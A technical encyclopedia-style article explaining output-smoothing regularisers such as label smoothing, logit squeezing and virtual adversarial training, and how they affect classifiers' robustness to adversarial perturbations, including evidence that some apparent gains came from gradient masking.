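# Output-smoothing regularisers and the robustness of machine learning models to small input changes

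## What it means for a model's output to be smooth

An output-smoothing regulariser is a term that developers add to a machine learning model's training loss to make its predictions less abrupt. Some penalise the model when its answer changes sharply between nearly identical inputs, and others penalise it for putting almost all its probability on one answer. Researchers have used both kinds to improve accuracy on new data. They have also taken an interest in both as a way to make models robust, so that a small change to an input does not change the answer.

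Models trained in the ordinary way have almost no robustness of this kind. Anyone who can compute how a classifier's loss responds to each pixel can make the classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports the effect on Swin-B, an image-recognition network, using the ImageNet benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. The network correctly classified 84.19% of untouched test photographs, but 0% when AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, could change every colour value by up to 4 of the 255 steps on its scale. Newer systems have the same weakness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that such attacks can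 mislead commercial models that read both images and text, and describes the problem as still largely unsolved.

### From scores to a decision

For each possible answer k, a classifier computes a raw score zₖ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into an output distribution, a set of probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network gives a photograph the logits 4 for "panda", 2 for "bear" and 1 for "gibbon". Softmax converts these into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the classifier predicts "panda". The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the next highest, here 2. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. This loss approaches zero only as p approaches one, so widening the gaps between the correct logit and the others continues to reduce it long after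 the network classifies the photograph correctly.

Halving all three logits changes the probabilities to about 63%, 23% and 14% and reduces the margin to 1, but the answer is still "panda". If the network halves its logits at every input, none of its decisions change. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that this holds for any positive rescaling. Two networks can therefore differ greatly in confidence even though exactly the same perturbations fool both.

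### How far the input moves, and how far the output

Saying that two inputs are close requires a measure of the distance between them. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation radius ε is the size of the largest perturbation considered, measured in the chosen norm. A radius means little without its norm, because the same perturbation can have very different sizes in different norms. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so a perturbation that changes each of them by 4/255 has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.016 and an ℓ2 size of about 6.1.

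The number of input values also explains why such small changes can have a large effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) works through the case where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the score is the difference between the top two logits, and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.001. An attacker who shifts every value by 4/255 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4, which is more than the panda's margin of 2. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights all have the same magnitude, the typical random change in the score is smaller by a factor of √150,528 (about 388), or roughly 0.006.

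Experiments show the same gap between random and chosen perturbations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) distorted images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations of about 0.06, chosen by an optimiser for the particular network, reduced accuracy to 0%. Robustness to noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

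Two quantities describe how far the output moves in response. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a distance:

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v

For a differentiable function with a single output and a convex domain, the smallest valid L in the ℓ2 norm is the least upper bound on the length of the gradient. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that softmax has a constant of 1/2. The probabilities can therefore move at most half as far as the logits, and the steepness comes from the layers before softmax.

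The KL divergence compares two output distributions p and q directly:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The KL divergence equals zero when the distributions p and q agree, and grows as q gives low probability to answers that are likely under p. If the model's output for a neighbour of the panda photograph were 40%, 55% and 5%, the divergence from the original distribution would be about 0.44. Swapping p and q generally gives a different number, so the order matters when a KL divergence is used as a training penalty.

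### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a stated attack can perturb each input within the radius. Because an attack can miss harmful perturbations, the measured value is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and how useful it is depends on the attack. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning for each new model. It combines two self-adjusting gradient searches, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and an attack that uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

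Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. It is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of answer within the radius. Correctness has to be checked separately because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses, a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable. A confident but wrong prediction can therefore have a valid certificate.

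Defences have improved since the early attacks. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the most robust model in the catalogue that Bunzel (2026) examined in *VanillaBench* reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

### Adversarial training

The usual way to reach such figures is to train on perturbed inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem over the model's parameters θ and the perturbation δ:

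minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the attacked input x + δ instead of x, with the same label y.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the search proceeds by projected gradient descent, or PGD. Under an ℓ∞ limit it usually starts from a random point within the radius. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves every value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Any value that has drifted more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. The cycle then repeats:

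x ← Project( x + α · sign(∇ₓ Loss) )

A single step of full size ε, without the repetition, is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

The loss has many separate peaks within the radius, so PGD could have settled on perturbations much weaker than the worst available. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached had very similar heights. They inferred that other attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, a record at the time. The restarts could not exclude a rare, much higher peak, so adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues observe that it minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

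### The general penalised loss

Output-smoothing regularisers share a simpler template:

training loss = fit + λ × smoothness penalty

The fit term, usually cross-entropy, rewards correct answers on the training data. The penalty measures some kind of abruptness in the output, and λ sets its weight relative to the fit term. When λ is zero, the model trains as usual. Raising λ makes the output smoother but worsens the fit. If the penalty measures change between inputs, a very large λ pushes the model towards a perfectly smooth but useless output, with the same distribution for every input.

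In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) tracked a KL-based measure of smoothness and found that it was almost perfect in untrained networks, because their outputs were close to uniform around every input. They also noted that several older regularisers could reach a good smoothness score by smoothing the model everywhere, which made it less accurate. A smoothness score is therefore of little use without the model's accuracy.

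Values of λ are not comparable between methods, because a KL divergence and a gradient length have different units and sizes. The strength of the penalty also depends on the radius ε. For small perturbations, the KL divergence grows with the square of their size, so doubling ε has roughly the same effect as quadrupling λ. Miyato and colleagues kept λ at 1 in all their experiments and used ε to control the strength of the penalty.

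Adversarial training fits the template after one line of algebra. The loss at the attacked input equals the loss at the clean input plus the rise from one to the other:

Loss(x + δ) = Loss(x) + [ Loss(x + δ) − Loss(x) ]

The bracketed term acts as a smoothness penalty with λ fixed at 1. A developer who separates the two parts can choose another λ or measure the change in the output without using the label.

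### Flattening and local stability

"Smoothing the output" can mean either flattening it or making it locally stable. Flattening makes the output distribution at a single input less peaked, for example by moving 99% confidence towards 90%. A flattening penalty depends only on p(x), not on the outputs at neighbouring inputs. Local stability means that the output distribution changes little between an input and its neighbours. A typical penalty for it is the largest KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) over all perturbations r within a given radius. This penalty is close to zero for a model that predicts "panda" with 99% confidence everywhere within that radius.

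Flattening a model's outputs might help against attacks for two reasons. First, cross-entropy training keeps pushing the logits apart, and a network can separate them by growing its weights, which makes its scores steeper functions of the input. A penalty on peaked outputs removes part of that pressure. Second, adversarial errors tend to be confident. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

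Halving the logits in the panda example flattens every output distribution without making the model more robust. It halves both the margin and the Lipschitz constant, so their ratio, which Lipschitz-based certificates use to calculate a safe distance, doesn't change. Flattening can therefore add robustness only if it changes the network in some way other than scaling down its logits. Changing the scale can also alter how well a gradient-based attack works without removing the harmful perturbations, which is one cause of the false robustness known as gradient masking.

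Local stability is more directly related to robustness, because an attack succeeds by making the output differ between neighbouring inputs, and the penalty targets that difference. The fit term is still needed to give the winning answer a large enough lead. If a small perturbation moves the probabilities in a two-way choice from 51/49 to 49/51, the KL divergence is about 0.0008, and the answer flips. A move from 60/40 to 58/42 has almost the same divergence but leaves the answer unchanged. Stability protects a decision only when the change in the output is small compared with the winning answer's lead, and flattening reduces that lead. A method that both stabilises and flattens the output can therefore have very small KL divergences and remain easy to attack.

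Both kinds of regulariser change what the network learns, whereas smoothing applied only at test time leaves the trained weights unchanged. An operator can divide the logits by a constant greater than 1, which softens the probabilities without altering the decision. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. This class can differ from the network's original answer, and the method can support a probabilistic guarantee of robustness, but each prediction requires running the network many times.

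### From input noise to distributional smoothing

Researchers penalised local change before they worried about attackers. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a term based on the network's derivatives so that small input changes would produce small output changes. They called the method double backpropagation and aimed to improve accuracy on characters the network had not seen. Others got a similar effect by adding random noise, or jitter, to the training inputs. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) showed in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy Input Data* that jitter approximates a smoothing regulariser, though averaging over the noise takes many more training presentations. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for small noise, training with jitter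 has the same minimum as training without it under a penalty on the squared first derivatives of the output. The variance of the noise serves as λ.

All of this concerned average behaviour under random disturbance. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues examined the worst case in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017). They used gradients to alter malicious PDF files so that they evaded support vector machines and neural networks, while keeping each file within a maximum distance from the original. Earlier evasion work had covered only linear classifiers and a restricted class of others. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image networks that year. They pointed out that it broke an assumption behind much of machine learning, that a model which is right at a point is also right very close to it. They suggested penalising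 bounds on each layer's Lipschitz constant.

Goodfellow and colleagues then tested the older method, training with random noise, against adversarial examples. Adversarial training with their one-step attack cut a network's error on adversarial MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. In control runs that trained with random noise of the same maximum size, the error was 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for another. Training with random noise gave almost no protection because the noise rarely points in a harmful direction.

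Miyato and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2015. They kept the separate penalty of the 1990s, but measured it in the most damaging direction they could find and replaced the loss on a label with the KL divergence between whole output distributions. Their regulariser could therefore smooth a model around unlabelled inputs.

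## Flattening the output: label smoothing, confidence penalties and logit penalties

Training with a flattening penalty takes little extra computation because it doesn't require a search for harmful perturbations. In 2018 and 2019, researchers reported that some of these penalties made image classifiers about as robust as adversarial training does. Nearly all of that robustness later disappeared under stronger attacks.

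### What each penalty does to the loss

An ordinary label puts a probability of 1 on the correct class. Label smoothing takes away a share α of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the resulting targets as 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The cross-entropy against these targets splits into two parts, where y is the correct class:

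loss = (1 − α) × (−log p_y) + α × (−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ)

The second part equals KL(u ‖ p) plus a constant, where u is the uniform distribution. Label smoothing is therefore an ordinary fit term plus a penalty with weight λ = α/(1 − α).

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit zₖ is the probability minus the target. With ordinary labels this is p_y − 1 for the correct class, which never reaches zero. With smoothed labels the derivative is zero once the probability equals its target, and beyond that point extra confidence raises the loss. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, make this visible by writing the loss in terms of the gaps Mᵢ between the correct logit and each of the others:

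loss = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Mᵢ)) + (α/K) Σᵢ Mᵢ

The first term falls as the gaps widen and the second rises. With ten classes, they balance at a gap of about 4.5 for α = 0.1 and 0.75 for α = 0.9.

The confidence penalty, which Pereyra and colleagues proposed in 2017, rewards the entropy of the output distribution, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ:

loss = −log p_y − β H(p)

Entropy H(p) is highest when all classes are equally likely, and subtracting β H(p) from the loss amounts to adding β KL(p ‖ u), the same divergence as in label smoothing but with the arguments swapped. The penalty adds β pₖ (log pₖ + H(p)) to the derivative of the loss with respect to logit k. Because of the factor pₖ, it has very little effect on the logits of classes that already have almost no probability, whereas label smoothing pushes the probability of every wrong class up towards α/K.

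Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits themselves. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced it, and for a single input it has the form

loss = −log p_y + β ‖z‖

The extra derivative, β zₖ/‖z‖, pulls every logit towards zero. Label smoothing constrains only the differences between logits, so adding 1,000 to all of them would leave its loss unchanged, but squeezing would penalise that shift too.

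Kannan and colleagues also proposed logit pairing, which adds the penalty λ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² to pull the logits of two inputs together. In clean logit pairing, x′ is another training image chosen at random, usually from a different class. Different classes need different logits, so the network can reduce this penalty only by making its logits less distinct, which flattens the output. In adversarial logit pairing, x′ is an attacked version of x, so the penalty directly encourages local stability. However, the network can also reduce this penalty by shrinking its logits, since multiplying them all by 0.1 cuts the penalty by a factor of 100.

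### The same boundary with a smoother output

A linear classifier with two classes shows why such a reduction can be worthless. Its score is w · x + b, and its answer changes at the boundary where the score is zero. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) writes the score as the weight norm ‖w‖ times the distance to that boundary. An input with a score of 2 under a weight norm of 4 therefore lies 0.5 from the boundary. The table shows what happens when a developer multiplies all the weights, including b, by 0.1.

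| | Original | Weights × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 4 | 0.4 |
| Score | 2 | 0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| KL divergence after a step of 0.6 towards the boundary | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score now varies ten times less, and the KL divergence is about 70 times smaller. But the step of 0.6 crosses the decision boundary in both cases, because a smoother score makes the prediction more robust only if the margin doesn't shrink in proportion.

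Unlike rescaling a trained model, penalising scale during training can change where the boundary lies. When the weights are small, images that the classifier already gets right still contribute noticeably to the loss, so the boundary depends on whole classes instead of a few difficult images near it. Galloway and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, using a one-step attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25. An earlier classifier without a strong weight penalty had an error of 99% under attack. A strong ℓ2 penalty on the weights reduced this to 64% but raised the error on clean digits from 1.6% to about 4%. The one-step attack is the worst possible one for a linear model, so the gain was not due to a weak attack, as it could be for a deep network.

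### The proposed replacement for adversarial training

Kannan and colleagues first used clean logit pairing as a control, to measure how much of adversarial pairing's benefit came from matching an image with its attacked version. To their surprise, it worked well without any attacked images. They suspected that it worked by shrinking the logits, so they tried logit squeezing as a more direct way to do this. With Gaussian noise added to the training images, squeezing gave 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under a 40-step PGD attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing reached 27.9% accuracy at a radius of 16/255 against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone.

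Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, gave a reason to expect such results. If the logits change roughly linearly around an image, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that turns class y into class j is

ε ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

where the denominator sums the absolute differences between the two gradients. They found that adversarial training shrinks both the logit gap and the gradient difference, but shrinks the gradient difference more. They asked whether a regulariser that reduced the logits directly would have the same effect.

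With label smoothing alone, the logit gap collapsed along with the gradients, and robustness fell slightly. On MNIST, smoothed networks trained without noise had 0% accuracy under PGD. Adding Gaussian noise during training made the gradients fall much further, and one network with α = 0.2 then reached 76.8%.

Shafahi and colleagues' best-known result came from CIFAR-10, where a network trained with label smoothing and noise kept over 73% accuracy under attack, compared with 64% for an adversarially trained one. The attack was black-box, using perturbations generated on a different network by 7-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. When the attacker could use the defended network's own gradients, the advantage shrank to about 50% for a squeezed network against 47% for adversarial training. With 1,000 PGD steps, the squeezed network fell to 40.94%, and they acknowledged that adversarial training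 did better against attacks of that strength. Their label-smoothed networks were also sensitive to the attacker's choice of loss, with one keeping 53.9% accuracy when PGD maximised the cross-entropy but 40.7% when it targeted the logit gap.

### Accuracy under stronger attacks

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own networks with clean pairing and squeezing, including the Gaussian noise. They then attacked the networks with PGD, searching over its step size and number of steps and restarting it up to 10,000 times per image. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test on label smoothing without noise, using attacks with better starting points. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, combined label smoothing with adversarial training on a one-step attack. They tested the result with a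 guided attack, which steers its search using a second network that has no gradient masking.

| Training method | Data and ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy under ordinary PGD | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | MNIST, 0.3 | 95.2% | 88.0% | Mosbach and colleagues |
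| Logit squeezing | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.9 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.8% | 0.15% | Fu and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.2% | 49.1% | Fu and colleagues |
| Label smoothing with one-step adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.9% | 29.7% | Naseer and colleagues |

The adversarially trained networks lost a few points, while those with flattened outputs lost most or all of their apparent robustness. Fu and colleagues' smoothed network also fell to 6.86% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy search.

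None of these tests used the exact networks of Shafahi and colleagues. Mosbach and colleagues chose different penalty weights and a larger radius on CIFAR-10, and Fu and colleagues left out the noise. *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Bae and Yoon, 2021) examined the combination of smoothing and Gaussian noise and concluded that it does not make a model more robust. Under its evaluation, the accuracy of some models that had falsely appeared robust dropped by up to 32%. These results contradict the claim that such regularisers could replace adversarial training.

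### How flattening misleads an attack

A model shows gradient masking when harmful perturbations exist but its gradients fail to lead an attack to them. Flattening the output can produce gradient masking in four steps.

1. Training holds the gaps between logits near a small target. A larger gap raises the loss as well as a smaller one, so the network learns an almost level output around the training images. Naseer and colleagues argue that the level region covers only a small neighbourhood, and that harmful perturbations remain beyond it.
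2. On a level surface, the gradient reflects minor ripples instead of the route to the decision boundary. PGD's steps remain the same size however small the gradient becomes, but they can go in the wrong direction.
3. The ripples also give the loss many separate peaks. A search with short steps climbs a nearby peak and stays there. Mosbach and colleagues found images for which PGD succeeded only from a favourable starting point.
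4. The evaluator counts each failed search as a robust prediction, and the reported accuracy rises.

Extreme confidence can also cause masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers trained on voting data that often give one class a probability of exactly 1. The derivative p_y − 1 is then zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. AutoAttack includes a loss that avoids this problem. It divides the gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss.

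### Checks that expose masking

Evaluators can detect a faulty attack by looking for results that a working one would not produce. A one-step attack should not reduce accuracy more than a many-step attack, yet Fu and colleagues' smoothed network had 67.2% accuracy after one step and 74.8% after 20. Perturbations computed on another network should not reduce accuracy more than those computed from the network's own gradients, yet PGD perturbations from an ordinarily trained network cut the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15%, while the two adversarially trained networks in the comparison kept at least 85%. Accuracy should also fall steadily as the radius grows, and reach zero when the attacker can change the pixels without limit.

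Another check is to change the attack's settings. Larger steps, more steps and many random restarts have little effect on a robust network's accuracy, but can sharply reduce a masked one's. An attack that does not need the network's gradients can help too, though the same misleading loss surface may hinder it. One such attack, which estimates slopes from the outputs at random nearby points, left Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with repeated restarts left it with 5.0%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which says that evaluators should adapt their attacks to the defence, use several different kinds and verify that each search has converged.

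Passing such checks does not prove that a network is robust. Shafahi and colleagues confirmed that unlimited perturbations reduced their squeezed network's accuracy to 0%. Nine restarts lowered it only to 49.86%, and plots of the loss around eight images looked smooth. Naseer and colleagues found that recent defences that used label smoothing also generally passed the standard tests. One of them, Feature Scattering, kept 42.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under 100-step PGD but only 1.1% under the guided attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that even TRADES, an established method that penalises the change in output at an attacked input, can show masking under certain training settings.

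### What flattening is still good for

Adversarial logit pairing did better than the penalties that need less computation, although its main result did not hold up. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked an ImageNet model trained with this method and reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6%. Mosbach and colleagues found that a modest benefit remained on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 16/255, a network with adversarial pairing kept 10.7% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for a network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On Tiny ImageNet, adding pairing to that mixed training raised accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. When the Tiny ImageNet network was trained only on attacked images, pairing raised accuracy under attack by just 0.2 points and lowered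 clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not rule out that some of the benefit came from masking.

Label smoothing also has uses unrelated to attacks. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) cites evidence that it makes models more tolerant of wrong training labels and improves calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration can improve without the decision boundary moving, so the scaling example does not contradict the calibration claim.

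Within adversarial training, smoothing can contribute to robustness, but how developers distribute it matters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training memorises the most difficult images without learning anything useful from them. When they removed the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images from the training set, the network had 0% robust accuracy on those images, compared with up to 100% when they were left in. Removing the hardest 10,000 raised robust accuracy on test images from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%.

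They then kept all the images and smoothed each label in proportion to its difficulty, so the easiest image kept its original label and the hardest received the most smoothing. Robust accuracy rose to 54.03%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. Applying the same average amount of smoothing equally to every image gave a robust accuracy of 51.99%. The robust accuracy figures come from a strong automated attack at a radius of 8/255.

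Naseer and colleagues found that label smoothing caused much less masking when combined with multi-step adversarial training. Later results from Lee and colleagues on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, suggest that evaluators still need to be careful. Uniform smoothing raised accuracy by 13.3 points under PGD but by only 3.2 points under the stronger attack.

The best way to distribute smoothing also depends on the goal. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) gives hard classes less smoothing than easy ones, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues do for individual images. Average robustness stayed about the same, but the least robust class became considerably more robust. Other methods replace the uniform targets with another model's predictions. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports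 that suitable soft targets improve adversarial training and reduce its overfitting, though researchers have no unified explanation for why.

Small amounts of smoothing can also help outside image recognition. In *DeepTrust* (2025), an Android malware detector became more robust when its labels moved 10% or 20% of the way towards another model's predictions, and less robust when they moved much further. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) found in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* that smoothing made the language model BERT significantly more robust to several popular text attacks and reduced its confident errors. Many text attacks use the model's confidence to choose which words to replace, so part of this gain may again come from flatter outputs hindering the attack's search.

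## Penalising change in the most sensitive direction: virtual adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues introduced virtual adversarial training (VAT) in 2015. This regulariser penalises the difference between a model's outputs at an input and at a nearby point, chosen by a quick search for the direction in which the output changes most. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) refined the method and tested it on convolutional networks, a standard design for images. VAT made classifiers much more accurate when labels were scarce. In later tests, it could also add robustness, but less than the same penalty with a slower, stronger search.

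### A penalty that needs no label

Miyato and colleagues measure smoothness at an input x by the largest KL divergence that any perturbation within the radius can cause:

LDS(x) = max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) )

LDS stands for local distributional smoothness. In the 2015 paper the formula has a minus sign in front, so that smoother models score higher. The 2017 version drops the sign, and a perfectly smooth model scores zero. The training loss adds the average of this quantity to the usual fit term:

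loss = average of −log p_y over labelled inputs + λ × average of LDS(x) over all inputs

Adversarial training needs the correct label y because its attack is designed to raise the loss on that label. Ideally, VAT would compare the output at x + r with the true probabilities of the labels at x. Nobody knows these for an unlabelled photograph, so VAT uses the model's current output p(x) instead, which is the "virtual" label. If the model currently gives a photograph an 84% chance of being a panda, the penalty pushes its output for nearby images towards 84% too, whether or not the animal is a panda. Miyato and colleagues justify the substitution on the grounds that p(x) should be close to the truth when the model has many labelled examples. This approximation is least accurate when labels are scarce, which is where VAT has been most useful.

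Each update treats p(x) as a constant and adjusts only the output at the neighbour. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) report that when they let both outputs change and gave the unlabelled images no fixed labels, their model learned to predict a uniform distribution for those images. Its test accuracy stayed close to random, even without an attack. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports no such collapse in a similar experiment, where fixing p(x) made no difference to the final performance, so the collapse seems to depend on the training setup.

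### Finding the most sensitive direction

The search for the most sensitive direction has to use the curvature of the KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at r = 0 and its gradient there is therefore also zero. This rules out the approach of the fast gradient sign method, which follows the gradient of the loss at x.

Suppose a perturbation changes each logit zₖ by Δzₖ. Substituting the softmax formula into the KL divergence gives

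KL = log( Σₖ pₖ exp(Δzₖ) ) − Σₖ pₖ Δzₖ

For small changes, this is approximately half the variance of the Δzₖ, with each class weighted by its probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is correct because such a shift doesn't change the softmax output. In the panda example, raising only the "bear" logit by 0.5 gives a divergence of about 0.013 by the approximation and about 0.014 by the exact formula.

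A small perturbation r changes the logits by about Jr, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input values. Writing the variance in matrix form then gives

KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) ) ≈ ½ rᵀHr, where H = Jᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )J

An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Among all perturbations r of length ε, rᵀHr is largest when r lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue μ, and the penalty is then about ½ε²μ.

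Computing that eigenvector directly is impractical. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, H has about 22.7 billion entries. VAT uses power iteration, which starts from a random direction d, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication magnifies the part of d that lies along an eigenvector by that eigenvalue, so the top eigenvector gradually dominates. The product Hd doesn't require H itself. Because the gradient of the divergence is zero at r = 0, its value a tiny distance ξ away along d reveals the curvature in that direction:

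Hd ≈ (1/ξ) × gradient of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) ) with respect to r, taken at r = ξd

### One training update

For each input in a batch, with or without a label, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Compute the output p(x) and hold it fixed.
2. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
3. Compute the output at x + ξd, and the gradient g of the KL divergence with respect to the perturbation.
4. Replace d with g/‖g‖. For more than one power iteration, go back to step 3.
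5. Set r = εd and compute KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) ).
6. Add the average of these divergences, times λ, to the fit term, and update the weights while treating r as a constant.

Step 6 ignores that changing the weights would also change r. When Miyato and colleagues included this dependence in 2015, it varied so erratically that the penalty stopped working well.

The radius ε sets how far from each input the model must stay smooth and also controls the strength of the penalty. The probe length ξ is used only to estimate the curvature, so it should be very small. Miyato and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ throughout. More power iterations bring d closer to the top eigenvector, but each one requires another pass through the network.

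One iteration was enough for accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. This is partly because H has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues when there are ten classes, so multiplying by H once reduces the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image to a subspace of at most nine. Miyato and colleagues inferred that the largest eigenvalue was also much larger than the second, but warned that other models and datasets might need more iterations.

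With no iterations, r is random noise of length ε. The average penalty then depends on the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the number of input values. For a two-class model of MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, random noise produces on average 1/784 of the worst-case penalty at the same radius. Noise also makes the updates more erratic. To test whether the erratic updates alone explained VAT's advantage, Miyato and colleagues gave the random version nine perturbations per update and its best value of λ, but it still did worse than VAT.

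However, the formula ½ rᵀHr gives the same value for r and −r, so the random start determines which of the two the search returns. For the linear classifier from the scaling example, with a score of 2 and a weight norm of 4, a step of 0.6 towards the boundary changes the answer and produces a divergence of 0.50. The same step away from the boundary leaves the answer unchanged and produces a divergence of 0.17. In this example, one-iteration VAT steps away from the boundary half the time. Repeated updates with new random starts will penalise both directions, but at any one update the measured penalty can be well below the true maximum. Uesato and colleagues describe a related problem with longer searches, in which following the gradient raises the predicted class's probability further if the random start has already raised it. They got better results by attacking the predicted class as if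 it were the label.

### How confidence shrinks the penalty

With two classes, the formula becomes simple. Let p be the probability of the first class and w the gradient of the score, which is the difference between the two logits. Then

KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p)(w · r)²

Suppose a perturbation changes the score by 0.4. The penalty is about 0.02 at p = 0.5 but about 0.0008 at p = 0.99, although the score is equally sensitive to the input in both cases. The penalty falls because softmax saturates near 0 and 1, where even a sizeable change in the score barely moves the probabilities.

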